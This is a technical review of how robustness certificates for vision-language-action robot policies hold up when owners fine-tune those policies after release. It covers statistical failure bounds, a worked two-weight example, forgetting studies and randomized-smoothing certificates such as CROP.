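# Certifying the robustness of robot policies that will be fine-tuned after release

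## Robot policies, fine-tuning after release, and what a certificate is

A robot policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. Engineers can prove or test that a given policy withstands a stated range of disturbances, such as camera noise, a heavier object or a push on the arm. A certificate states this result for the policy they examined and includes the evidence. But makers release many policies expecting someone to train them further (fine-tune them) for a new gripper or a new kitchen. The fine-tuned policy is a different function from the certified one. It is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds, or whether a guarantee given before release could cover later changes.

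### Policies, episodes and the closed loop

The largest robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a policy as π(A_t | o_t) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. The observation o_t consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings at time t. A_t is a "chunk", a short run of future actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk. Most of the recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, and most use only the current observation.

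A policy of this kind works in a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation. For example, an arm reaching for an object may hide it from the camera (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). An image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next, but a robot that closes its gripper too early has to continue from a situation that its training data may never have contained. A well-known bound from machine-learning theory limits a model's error on new data by its error on old data plus a measure of how far the two sets of data differ. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, refuse to treat this bound as a guarantee for control, because errors in a closed loop alter later observations and compound.

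The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, specify it by five things: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution μ of starting states, and a reward r. An episode is one attempt at the task. It starts in a state s₀ drawn from μ and runs for T decision steps, where T is the horizon. The states and actions along the way form a trajectory τ, whose probability is

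P(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The policy appears in this product once for every step, so a slight change to π changes T factors, and with them the situations the robot encounters. Small error rates add up over long episodes. If each of 1,000 decisions carried an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, the robot would finish only 37% of its episodes.

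Real robots fit the scheme loosely. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the observation and the instruction together as the state, and gives a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 otherwise. But the outcome of a grasp depends on how heavy and how slippery the object is, and a camera image doesn't reveal either.

### How a released policy changes

Supervised fine-tuning is the default. An operator steers the robot through the new task, the system records images and commands, and training pushes the network towards the operator's actions. According to Kadam and Parsa, an improved fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 76.5% to 97.1% on a standard set of simulated tasks. But training on actions can also erode the general knowledge that led developers to choose a web-trained model.

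One party can collect the demonstrations while another runs the training. Gemini Robotics On-Device is a Google DeepMind model whose weights customers cannot inspect. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a humanoid robot by submitting two hours of demonstrations per task to the company's fine-tuning service, which returned a tuned policy. They let that policy attempt each task 100 times, labelled the better and worse stretches of each attempt, and submitted the labelled recordings as new training data. After two such rounds, the success rate was close to 100%.

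Two details of the procedure matter for certification. The service restarts from the base model at every submission, so the second policy is not a small update to the first. The team also ran each training twice on the same data and kept the run that did better on held-out demonstrations, so each dataset produced two networks. A customer of such a service, whether a factory owner or the integrator who fits the robot into a production line, can test the returned policy but cannot measure how far its parameters have moved.

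With open weights, the owner can also do the training, and low-rank updates reduce the computing resources it takes. The method keeps the released weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, training only B and A. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 32 hold about 262,000 between them. Training fewer numbers does not by itself limit how much the robot's behaviour changes, since W + BA can give a different output from W on almost any input.

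Reinforcement learning relies less on the demonstrator. The robot tries the task, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to better outcomes more likely. The company Physical Intelligence trained its model π*0.6 on a mixture of demonstrations, autonomous attempts and expert interventions, for jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. On the hardest jobs, the robot's throughput more than doubled and its failure rate fell by roughly half. At the robot maker AgiBot, Wang and colleagues ran a shared policy on 16 two-armed robots, trained it on the fleet's experience while the robots worked, and periodically sent them the updated version. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks.

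*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a simpler learning rule, used on a fleet of up to 96 robots. The policy learns to imitate the robots' own successful episodes, and failures are used only to choose which parts of those episodes it trains on more often. The success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still label each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but they supply no new actions. During this process, robots in the same fleet may be running different versions of the policy.

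Some methods train only a small addition. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network to a VLA and trains it with a few minutes to a few hours of practice on the robot. *eRLT* (2026) keeps the VLA frozen throughout the practice and trains only light modules around it. This leaves the released network intact but still changes the robot's actions.

A policy can also adapt without any change to its parameters. *VLRLA* (2026) equips a VLA to use a running record of its past observations, actions and rewards, so that success improves during deployment with fixed weights. *Dejavu* (2025) pairs a frozen VLA with a growing bank of experience. The system looks up a similar earlier moment and computes a correction to the proposed action. Strictly, this is not fine-tuning, which changes parameters, but the distinction matters little to a person standing next to the robot.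 The robot adapts on its own, nobody has to approve a new version, and comparing the weight files before and after would show no difference.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has five parts, and leaving any of them vague makes it hard to know what somebody has certified.

1. The object examined. This means the parameters, and also any memory, added module or control software that helps to determine the actions. In *ExpReS-VLA* (2025), a method for adapting a VLA to one workplace, the parameters carry a time index, θ_t. A certificate for such a robot has to state which t it concerns.
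2. The property. Cloete and colleagues use "reach-avoid": the robot must reach its goal within a time limit and must not touch a hazard on the way. They attach a number to each trajectory that is non-negative only if the trajectory has the property.
3. The disturbances. These can form a set, such as every change of up to 2% in the brightness of each pixel, or a probability distribution, such as random noise of a given strength.
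4. The assumptions, for instance that the friction of the floor lies in a certain range, or that test episodes resemble those in use.
5. The confidence, where the evidence is a sample.

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives an example of a statistical certificate. The evaluator fixes two noise settings, runs N episodes under them and counts the failures. The count gives an upper bound on the true failure probability at a chosen confidence, say 90%, and the policy passes only if this bound is below a reliability threshold. The confidence expresses how far to trust the estimate, while the threshold sets how much risk the deployer will accept. High confidence therefore doesn't justify deployment if the bound itself is too high, as when a robot is certified with 99.9% confidence to drop fewer than one plate in five.

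### Proof, statistical bound and score

The word "certified" covers two sorts of evidence that differ a good deal, and people often put a third, weaker sort in their place.

A deductive proof establishes that the robot's trajectory has the property for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance in a given set. It doesn't rely on sampling, so the guarantee has no confidence level and covers the worst case as well as the typical one. The proof requires a mathematical description of the network and, if the property concerns a whole episode, of the robot and its surroundings. Cloete and colleagues point out that control-theoretic safeguards generally need a model of the environment for this reason, so they can't be used where no model exists. The theorem applies only to the system as described, so a valid proof that assumes a dry floor can be useless on a wet one.

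A statistical bound needs no such model. The tester treats the robot and its surroundings as a black box, samples episodes and counts the failures. This gives a limit on the failure rate averaged over the distribution of test conditions, but the average can hide consistent failures under rare conditions. Suppose that one lighting condition in 10,000 makes a robot drop its load every time. A bound of 0.1% on the failure rate may still be true, but it offers no protection against a person who has found that lighting condition and can reproduce it.

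An empirical robustness score is a success rate under some chosen variations, with no bound attached. Such scores are useful because a policy that succeeds in clean scenes can still fail when the scenes vary. On the *XPolicyLab* (2026) leaderboard for RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the first-placed policy in August 2026 succeeded in 77.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 1.9% in randomized ones. The third-placed policy, π0.5, scored 70.7% and 46.0%. But the randomized scenes include only the variations that the benchmark's designers thought of, and a robot at work will meet others.

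Companies often report success rates without the number of trials. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. A Chinese news article, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), reports that a humanoid robot sorted parts with 96% success in a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, running the VLA together with a second model that tracked the overall workflow. The article adds that the company did not disclose the number of trials. A 96% success rate could mean one failure in 25 independent trials or 40 failures in 1,000. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 17.6% in the first case, but only a little over 5% in the second.

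### The zero-failure bound

The simplest statistical certificate comes from a test without a single failure. Let p be the policy's true and unknown probability of failing in an episode. One episode succeeds with probability 1 − p, and N independent episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. Now pick a rate e and ask how easily a policy worse than e could slip through. If p is greater than e, the chance of N straight successes is smaller than (1 − e)^N. Choose e so that

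(1 − e)^N = b, which gives e = 1 − b^(1/N).

A tester who declares "the failure rate is at most e" after N straight successes will then have a probability of at most b of passing a policy whose failure rate exceeds e, which gives a confidence of 1 − b. For N = 1,000 and b = 0.001, e is about 0.0069, so a thousand episodes without a failure support the claim, with 99.9% confidence, that the policy fails less than about 0.7% of the time. The 99.9% describes the reliability of the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular policy is safe.

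| Episodes, all successful | Bound e at 95% confidence | Bound e at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% |

For small e, the bound is close to ln(1/b)/N, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many episodes, whereas raising the confidence takes relatively few more. Reducing e to 0.1% at 99.9% confidence requires 6,905 episodes without a failure. At three minutes each, that is about 345 hours of robot time, and a single failure would mean the run no longer establishes that bound.

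When failures do occur, the same reasoning applies with a longer sum. For k failures in N episodes, the bound is the e at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals b:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · e^i · (1 − e)^(N − i) = b.

Cloete and colleagues used this version for a simulated navigation robot. About 10,000 episodes gave an upper bound of 0.009 on the failure rate at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷. With no failures, the bound would have been about 0.0016. The best result in *Learning from Fleet Experience* was 99.2% success over 120 trials, which means one failure. For that result, the formula gives a failure rate of at most 3.9% at 95% confidence.

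Even that reading is generous, because it assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of use. The 120 trials used two robots, 60 trials on each, and no number of further trials on those robots would reveal a fault that many other machines have but these two lack. The reading also assumes that the number of trials does not depend on the results. A tester who watches the tally and stops when it looks favourable needs a different formula, from the theory of sequential tests.

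The derivation also multiplies N copies of the same 1 − p, which is valid only if the policy stays the same for all N episodes. An update changes p. Cloete and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning each update shifts the distribution from which the episodes come, so a guarantee established for one policy does not transfer directly to the next. If the owner fine-tunes the robot after 1,000 flawless episodes, the new policy has no flawless episodes to count, and without a further argument linking the two policies, the only bound is e = 1.

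## What a certificate must cover when the policy will change

The evidence used to certify a robot's policy does not cover the policy that results from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does not in itself make the robot unsafe, and the new policy may well be better than the old one. But for a certificate to remain valid after the update, it would have to cover policies that do not exist yet, which is a much broader claim than the original.

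### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Let θ₀ stand for the released parameters and Δ for the set of disturbances. A certificate for the released policy has the form

for every disturbance δ in Δ, the policy with parameters θ₀ has the required property.

The words "for every" apply only to the disturbances, and θ₀ is a constant. Fine-tuning replaces θ₀ with other parameters θ₁, which the statement does not cover. Even if θ₁ is close to θ₀, the two policies may behave differently, as Kadam and Parsa found when they fine-tuned OpenVLA with low-rank updates for a UR5 arm. The training curves showed no sign of a problem, as the error soon fell to zero and the accuracy on the training actions reached 100%. But on check examples that they had validated earlier, the fine-tuned model gave markedly different outputs for identical inputs.

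A policy that acts differently also reaches different states, which the old proof or test episodes may not cover. Its performance can also get worse in states that the robot stops visiting during training. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) distinguishes a "close" part of a task, which the agent meets early in fine-tuning, from a "far" part, which it reaches only later and which the pretrained policy already handled well. Practice on the close part could damage performance on the far part, depending on how much the two differed. The agent forgot nothing when the difference was set to 0.01, some of the far part at 0.1, and all of it at 1.

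Owners also tend to fine-tune because something besides the policy has changed, such as the task, the payload or a camera. *RoboAda* (2026) shows that such a change can make a policy with fixed parameters fail. With a downward load of 35 newtons (roughly the weight of 3.6 kg) in the gripper, the frozen policy planned the right route but timed out after 280 steps, while a version that adapted during the attempt finished in 167. With one joint weakened to 80% of its torque, the frozen policy timed out after 520 steps, while the adaptive version finished in 217. Neither change was visible to the cameras before the robot moved.

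The statement that an owner would need is therefore

for every θ in U, every δ in Δ and every f in F, the policy with parameters θ has the required property over T steps.

Here U is the set of permitted updates, and F is the set of possible dynamics, meaning the payloads, frictions and motor strengths that the robot may meet. U cannot contain everything. Some parameter values make the arm swing into the nearest person, and enough demonstrations of that behaviour would presumably lead training to them. An advance guarantee must therefore either restrict U or rest on something other than the policy. (A set U for which somebody has proved the statement is a safe parameter region.)

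### A policy with two weights

A very small policy can show how the two kinds of change interact. It has two inputs, x = (x₁, x₂), and two weights, w = (w₁, w₂). It picks action A if w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and action B otherwise. If w = (3, 4) and x = (1, −0.5), then w·x = 3 − 2 = 1, so the policy picks A with a margin of 1.

Adding a disturbance δ to the input changes the sum to w·x + w·δ. A disturbance of length r can lower the sum by at most ‖w‖r, where ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5 is the length of the weight vector. The decision stays at A as long as 1 − 5r is positive, so the certified radius is 1/5 = 0.2. This certificate is exact because a disturbance of length 0.2 in the worst direction moves the input to (0.88, −0.66), where the sum is zero.

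Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights to (2.6, 4.4). The policy still picks A on the undisturbed input, but the margin is now 2.6 − 2.2 = 0.4. The weight vector's length is now about 5.11, so the radius is 0.4/5.11, or about 0.078. The radius fell by 61%, although neither weight changed by more than 14%. A disturbance of length 0.1, well within the old certified radius, can now flip the decision.

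Could the manufacturer have promised anything beforehand? Say that each weight may move by up to 0.4, and call the change u. The sum after both changes is

(w + u)·(x + δ) = w·x + u·x + w·δ + u·δ.

The original margin w·x is 1. The weight change alone can take away at most 0.4 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.6, and the input change alone at most 5r. The last term, u·δ, is the one in which the weight change and the input change multiply. As u has a length of at most 0.4√2, this term can take away a further 0.4√2·r. The decision is safe if

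0.4 − (5 + 0.4√2)·r > 0, which gives r < 0.4/(5 + 0.4√2), about 0.072.

The bound must include the product of the two small quantities. Dropping it would give a radius of 0.4/5 = 0.08, which is too large because the permitted weights (2.6, 4.4) fail at 0.078. With the term included, the bound is sound but slightly pessimistic, because it combines the weight change that reduces the margin most with the one that lengthens the weight vector most, and no single update does both.

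If each weight may move by up to c, the same steps give a radius of (1 − 1.5c)/(5 + c√2):

| Permitted change per weight, c | Radius guaranteed in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.165 |
| 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 0.4 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.017 |
| 0.67 or more | none |

So the manufacturer can buy freedom to update with robustness to disturbance, but only until the margin runs out.

A deep network produces more products of weight and input changes. Two layers without the usual non-linear step between them give (W₂ + U₂)(W₁ + U₁)(x + δ), which expands into eight terms, including U₂U₁δ, a product of three changes. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) bounds the effect of changing the input and one layer's weights together, and finds that the error grows with the size of the weight matrices it passes through. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks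 and its Applications* (2026) keeps the input fixed and derives the smallest weight change that breaks a decision, using a limit on how fast the output can change with the weights. For the two-weight policy, that smallest change is the margin divided by the length of x, or about 0.89. Both results apply to a single decision, but a robot makes hundreds in a row.

### What the certificate has to range over

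Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, give a bound that covers a whole episode. They compare the expected reward of an expert policy with that of a VLA trained by reinforcement learning, and show that the gap is at most a constant times

H · L_r · L_f^H · (ε + Σδᵢ + λε_s + σ√d).

H is the horizon, and L_r and L_f limit how fast the reward and the next state can change with the current state and action. In the brackets, ε is the policy's error before practice begins, and δᵢ is the largest change in behaviour that update i causes in any state. The product λε_s is the policy's sensitivity to its input times the size of the observation noise, and σ√d is the noise in the d components of the action.

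The formula is more useful as a list of what a certificate must cover than as a certificate itself. If L_f is 1.05 and the episode lasts 200 steps, the factor L_f^H alone is about 17,000. The theorem also assumes that the reward changes at a limited rate, but the reward used in the method jumps from 0 to 1 at success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that δᵢ cannot be computed in practice, and they penalize the average change over sampled states instead. Still, the term Σδᵢ corresponds to a real problem. When they moved a policy to new simulated tasks with rotated images and noisy actions, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its success rate as fine-tuning continued. Their method, which penalizes both large updates and sensitivity to the input, improved on the policy's success rate before fine-tuning by 8 and 16 percentage points on two of the tasks.

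The bound leaves out several things that differ between one fine-tuning job and the next. A fuller list has eight entries.

1. Observations. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, a different method with the same name, tested VLAs under 17 disturbances of the images, instructions, actions and surroundings. An existing defence that cleans up camera images gained 4.0 points on average against image disturbances and nothing against the others, so the certificate has to name each channel.
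2. Dynamics, including the motors. In the same tests the policy π0 succeeded in 52.4% of attempts when the action noise was 2.5% of the permitted range, and failed completely at 5%.
3. Parameters. The certificate has to state which values are in U, for instance every weight within 0.4 of its released value.
4. Training data. Fifty careful demonstrations and fifty careless ones lead to different policies, and corrupted ones can plant a backdoor that survives later fine-tuning.
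5. Update procedure. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, trained π0.5 twice by reinforcement learning from the same starting checkpoint with the same settings, except that one run had extra training terms. These rewarded the policy for ignoring irrelevant changes in the scene and reacting to relevant ones. Under unseen textures, lighting, object positions and clutter, the ordinary run succeeded in 46.25% of attempts and the other in 62.87%.
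6. Number of updates. If the two-weight policy may move by 0.1 per weight at each update, six updates leave a guaranteed radius of 0.017 and seven leave none.
7. Horizon. Because small risks per step add up, a longer new task can break a limit on failures that the old one met.
8. Architecture. A second camera or a new gripper may need extra inputs, outputs or layers. The new network then has parameters that θ₀ lacks, and the distance between the two is undefined until somebody says how to measure it.

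A certificate that holds for every parameter vector θ in a set U does not need separate clauses for the fine-tuning data, the procedure and the number of updates, provided that somebody checks that the final parameters lie in U. The alternative is to define the permitted updates by the process, for example "at most 100 demonstrations at this learning rate". The owner can follow such a rule without measuring anything, but the manufacturer must prove what parameters the process can produce, and that is very hard for a network with billions of parameters. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service see neither the parameters nor the training, so they cannot check either condition themselves.

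### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The robot is still safe after fine-tuning" can mean that the robot still performs the source task safely, that it performs the new task safely, or that the policy is still robust to disturbances. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The source-task claim is that the robot still does its old job within the old limits. Kadam and Parsa's check examples are relevant to this claim because they can be used to compare the two models on inputs from before the update. The two-weight policy would pass such a check because it still picks A on the original input, even though it has lost most of its robustness.

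The claim about the new task needs its own specification. A certificate for stacking plates may not limit pouring speed, so a robot that still stacks plates as certified after fine-tuning can be dangerous when it pours from a kettle. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tested fine-tuned policies on real robots, with the same number of demonstrations for each task and 25 trial slots per policy and task. The evaluators stopped two evaluations for safety reasons. They stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial of a drawer task and GR00T N1.7 after nine trials of a microwave task, and scored the remaining slots as zeros. A policy that is too dangerous to test can therefore have much the same success rate as one that is merely clumsy.

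The robustness claim compares the disturbances that the policy withstands before and after the update. It can hold while the source-task claim fails, because a policy may become steadier under pushes but worse at its original task. Testing the robustness claim requires applying the same kind of disturbance to both versions, which few robot studies do.

### What robots forget

Most of the published measurements concern catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses abilities it learned earlier. Researchers often call the remedy "robust" fine-tuning, but they mean that the policy performs well in new scenes or on old tasks, not that it withstands a disturbance of a stated size.

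Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, fine-tuned a general-purpose VLA on two real tasks, wiping a whiteboard (50 demonstrations) and putting plates in a rack (100). They collected each set of demonstrations in a single setting. In that setting, ordinary fine-tuning methods reached 70–80% success. With different objects, backgrounds or camera views, the same policies averaged 30–50%. The remedy, called RETAIN, is to average the parameters from before and after fine-tuning:

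θ = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after.

The team chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 using one unfamiliar scene, then tested on two others. The merged policies scored over 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard. They also did about as well as the original policy on other tasks. In simulation, the policy lost more of its ability on old tasks the longer ordinary fine-tuning ran. A lower learning rate slowed this loss but also reduced success on variations of the new task.

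Each score for the new tasks comes from only ten trials, with partial credit for steps such as lifting the eraser. Even with pass-or-fail scoring, seven successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 35% and 93%, at 95% confidence. The test of old abilities consists of 44 attempts across 17 instructions. If all 44 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 6.6%. The study therefore gives good reason to try merging and some support for the source-task claim about ability, but it did not test adversarial disturbances or measure safety. Tests of the two original policies also do not cover the merged policy, which averages the parameters from the start and end of training. Because training followed a strongly curved path between those two points, the merged policy did not exist at any stage of training.

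In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained general vision-language models on robot data and repeatedly tested their visual understanding during training. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing general picture questions into the training data at a one-to-one ratio did not prevent the decline.

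This measures lost ability, not lost robustness. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers, not necessarily that it couldn't see the objects. A plain VLA built on the same Qwen3-VL model still completed 55.2% of attempts in a simulated robot benchmark. When the team paired the trainable model with a frozen copy of the original, success rose to about 65%, so the knowledge that training erases probably does help the robot. These tests do not measure how either version copes with a disturbance of stated size.

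Fine-tuning on robot data can avoid such a collapse. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the forgetting to a mismatch between robot commands and the text the model was originally trained on. They rewrote the commands as ordinary phrases, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", and trained only with low-rank updates. The resulting policy kept over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images. A certificate that described the update only as "fine-tuning on robot data" would cover both this procedure and the one that took Qwen3-VL to 0.04%.

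### Robustness before and after an update

Researchers have tested whether image classifiers stay robust after fine-tuning, and the results are discouraging. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) sought to adapt a robust model to new data without "catastrophically forgetting the robustness" it started with. Yamada and Otani (2022) found in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* that classifiers made robust on one large image collection did not retain that robustness when all their parameters were fine-tuned for another. *BIRD* (2025) still describes the loss as common.

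In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models step by step as they were fine-tuned with seven methods. On one dataset, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under small adversarial changes to the pixels rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% as training continued. The team's explanation is that the model first uses robust features from its original training, then picks up many weak clues in the new data that are predictive but easy to disturb. Someone who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have trained past the most robust version.

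The clearest comparison for robots is in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, by Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025). They took policies that had been trained on recorded data to control three simulated walking robots, and fine-tuned them with a million steps of practice. They tested the policies by scaling the joint commands up or down by as much as 30% (50% for the Ant robot), either at random or in the most harmful combination a search could find. The table shows scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning, which had no disturbances during practice. Each score is an average over five training runs with 100 episodes each, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

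| Robot | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversarial disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 → 88.5 | 62.9 → 78.5 | 13.7 → 16.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 → 92.7 | 75.0 → 73.4 | 12.1 → 41.0 |
| Ant | 119.9 → 127.7 | 86.6 → 103.4 | −21.0 → 32.9 |

This fine-tuning raised adversarial scores for all three robots, though Hopper's barely rose. Hopper's largest loss was in undisturbed walking. Training with adversarial disturbances raised Hopper's adversarial score much further, to 83.5, and Ayabe and colleagues conclude that robustness "is not automatically acquired". Hopper's undisturbed score also varied during one longer run, which adjusted the amount of disturbance to the robot's progress. The score was 100.2 after one million steps, 75.0 after two million and 97.5 after three million.

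These policies had little adversarial robustness to lose, and they practised the same task throughout. A certified robot's policy, by contrast, starts out robust and is then trained for something else. Two other before-and-after studies have the same limitation, because both started from ordinary VLAs. *VLA-RFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a VLA's success when objects, goals or the gripper started in shifted positions, with gains of more than six points both for shifted goals alone and for all the shifts combined. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) finds reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning under changes of wording and execution, and equal under visual changes. A direct test of the robustness claim would be to fine-tune a robust robot policy in the ordinary way and measure how much robustness remained, as Yamada and Otani did for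 images.

Such a test also has to search for new attacks after the update. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed adversarial patches, patterns designed to mislead the network, in view of both cameras of simulated robots. Success fell from 97.2% to 22.2% on one set of tasks and from 93.2% to 10.0% on a set of longer ones. The team then added to these two policies the parameter change that had made a policy for other tasks resistant. Success recovered to 87.2% and 68.6% against the original patches, which had been designed for the policies before the change, but only to 72.6% and 34.6% against new patches designed for the changed policies. For the longer tasks, more than half of the apparent gain came from testing the changed policy with patches designed for the original one.

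## Robustness to disturbed observations over a whole episode

A robot's observations can be wrong because of sensor noise, a dirty lens or deliberate interference. Randomized smoothing can certify a policy against small errors like these. The robot adds random noise to each observation before passing it to the policy, and a statistical argument then bounds how much any further small change to the observations could affect the result. The method needs only the policy's outputs, so in principle it applies to networks far too large for a deductive proof.

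### Smoothing a single decision

Take a policy that picks one of several actions. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the observation, record the action that the policy picks, and repeat many times with fresh noise. The smoothed policy takes the action that comes up most often. If this action comes up with probability p, no disturbance shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed policy's choice. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.95, the radius is about 0.16. The length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, as it was for the two-weight policy.

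The formula works because a disturbance only moves the centre of the distribution of noisy observations. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, and most of the observations that led to the chosen action remain likely. In the worst case, the policy's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the disturbance. A disturbance of length r then lowers the action's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r equals σΦ⁻¹(p).

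In practice the tester has to estimate p by sampling. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) does this for simulated robots that cross a shared grid, using 500 noisy copies of each observation, σ = 0.10 and 99.9% confidence. Even if all 500 copies lead to the same action, the tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.986, so the largest radius this test can certify is about 0.22. The radius measures how stable a choice is, not how good it is, so a robot that always waits, whatever it sees, would get that maximum.

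### Why an episode is harder

Even if each of a robot's 100 decisions had one of these certificates, the episode as a whole would not be certified. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows why with a two-step example. The argument for one decision compares two noise clouds with the same shape but different centres. In an episode, the attacker can see the robot's first action, which reveals something about the noise the robot drew, and can choose the second disturbance to suit that noise. Over the two steps together, the disturbed observations no longer form a shifted copy of the original cloud, so the theorem for one decision does not apply.

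The closed loop adds a second difficulty, because one altered action takes the robot to a state that the undisturbed episode never reached and for which nobody has computed a radius.

If the disturbance stays below the radius at every step, no action changes, and in a deterministic environment the robot earns exactly the reward it would have earned anyway. But one step with a small radius is enough to void this guarantee, and such steps tend to be ones where the choice of action hardly matters. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) plotted the radius through games of Pong. It was low when the ball set off towards the opponent, rose steeply as the ball approached the policy's own paddle, and fell sharply once the opponent had missed. The radius is likely to be small for similar reasons when a robot arm crosses empty space.

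A guarantee on the total reward, or on success, allows a robot's actions to change when the change is harmless. It also suits robots better than a guarantee on each action, because their commands are usually continuous and almost any disturbance alters a joint command slightly. Kumar and colleagues point out that earlier certificates for individual actions could not handle tasks with continuous actions.

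### CROP: certificates for actions and for reward

CROP applies to policies that give each action a score, the total reward they expect to follow from it, and then take the action with the highest score. In what Wu and colleagues call local smoothing, the policy averages each score over 10,000 noisy copies of the current observation. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, let q₁ be the best and q₂ the second best. The certified radius for that state is

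r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Scores of 0.6 and 0.5 give a radius of 0.13σ, and scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.64σ. Raising the noise level σ increases the radius for given scores but also brings the scores closer together, so each policy has a best noise level.

Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway (a road-crossing game), pole balancing and simulated motorway driving. They scaled the game images so that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On Freeway, a policy trained against worst-case disturbances reached its best radius, 1.6, at σ = 1.0. Two policies trained to keep their actions steady under disturbance reached radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0 with no loss of score. On Pong, almost every policy needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03.

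The Freeway figures are probably less impressive than they look. A disturbance of length 2.0 is large enough to change every pixel in a 10-by-10 patch by 0.2, but noise of strength 4.0 overwhelms an image whose values run from 0 to 1. The policies probably acted much the same whatever they saw, and a Freeway player can score just by walking forwards.

For the total reward, CROP has two approaches. Global smoothing treats the noise of the whole episode as one long input. An attacker who can change each of H observations by up to ε can produce a total change of at most ε√H. If p is the percentile of the reward that the tester wants to guarantee under attack, it is at least the percentile

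p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

of the reward in noisy episodes without an attacker. For a median (p = 0.5) over 500 steps, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, p′ is 0.13. The tester runs the noisy policy 10,000 times, finds the reward that 13% of the runs fail to exceed, and certifies that reward (less a small allowance for sampling error) as a lower bound on the median under attack. Once ε exceeds about 0.15σ, the required percentile is too low for 10,000 runs to establish at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average reward, which they describe as "too loose to have any practical usage".

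Their proof for global smoothing assumes that the noise for every step is known in advance, so they acknowledge that it does not hold against an attacker who adapts. Their second approach does not have this weakness. It searches through all the episodes that an attacker could cause:

1. At each state, the search computes a radius for the second-best action, the third-best and so on, and lists every action that a disturbance of size ε could bring about.
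2. It follows each of these actions to the next state and does the same there, which produces a tree of possible episodes.
3. The lowest total reward in the tree is the certified value for ε.
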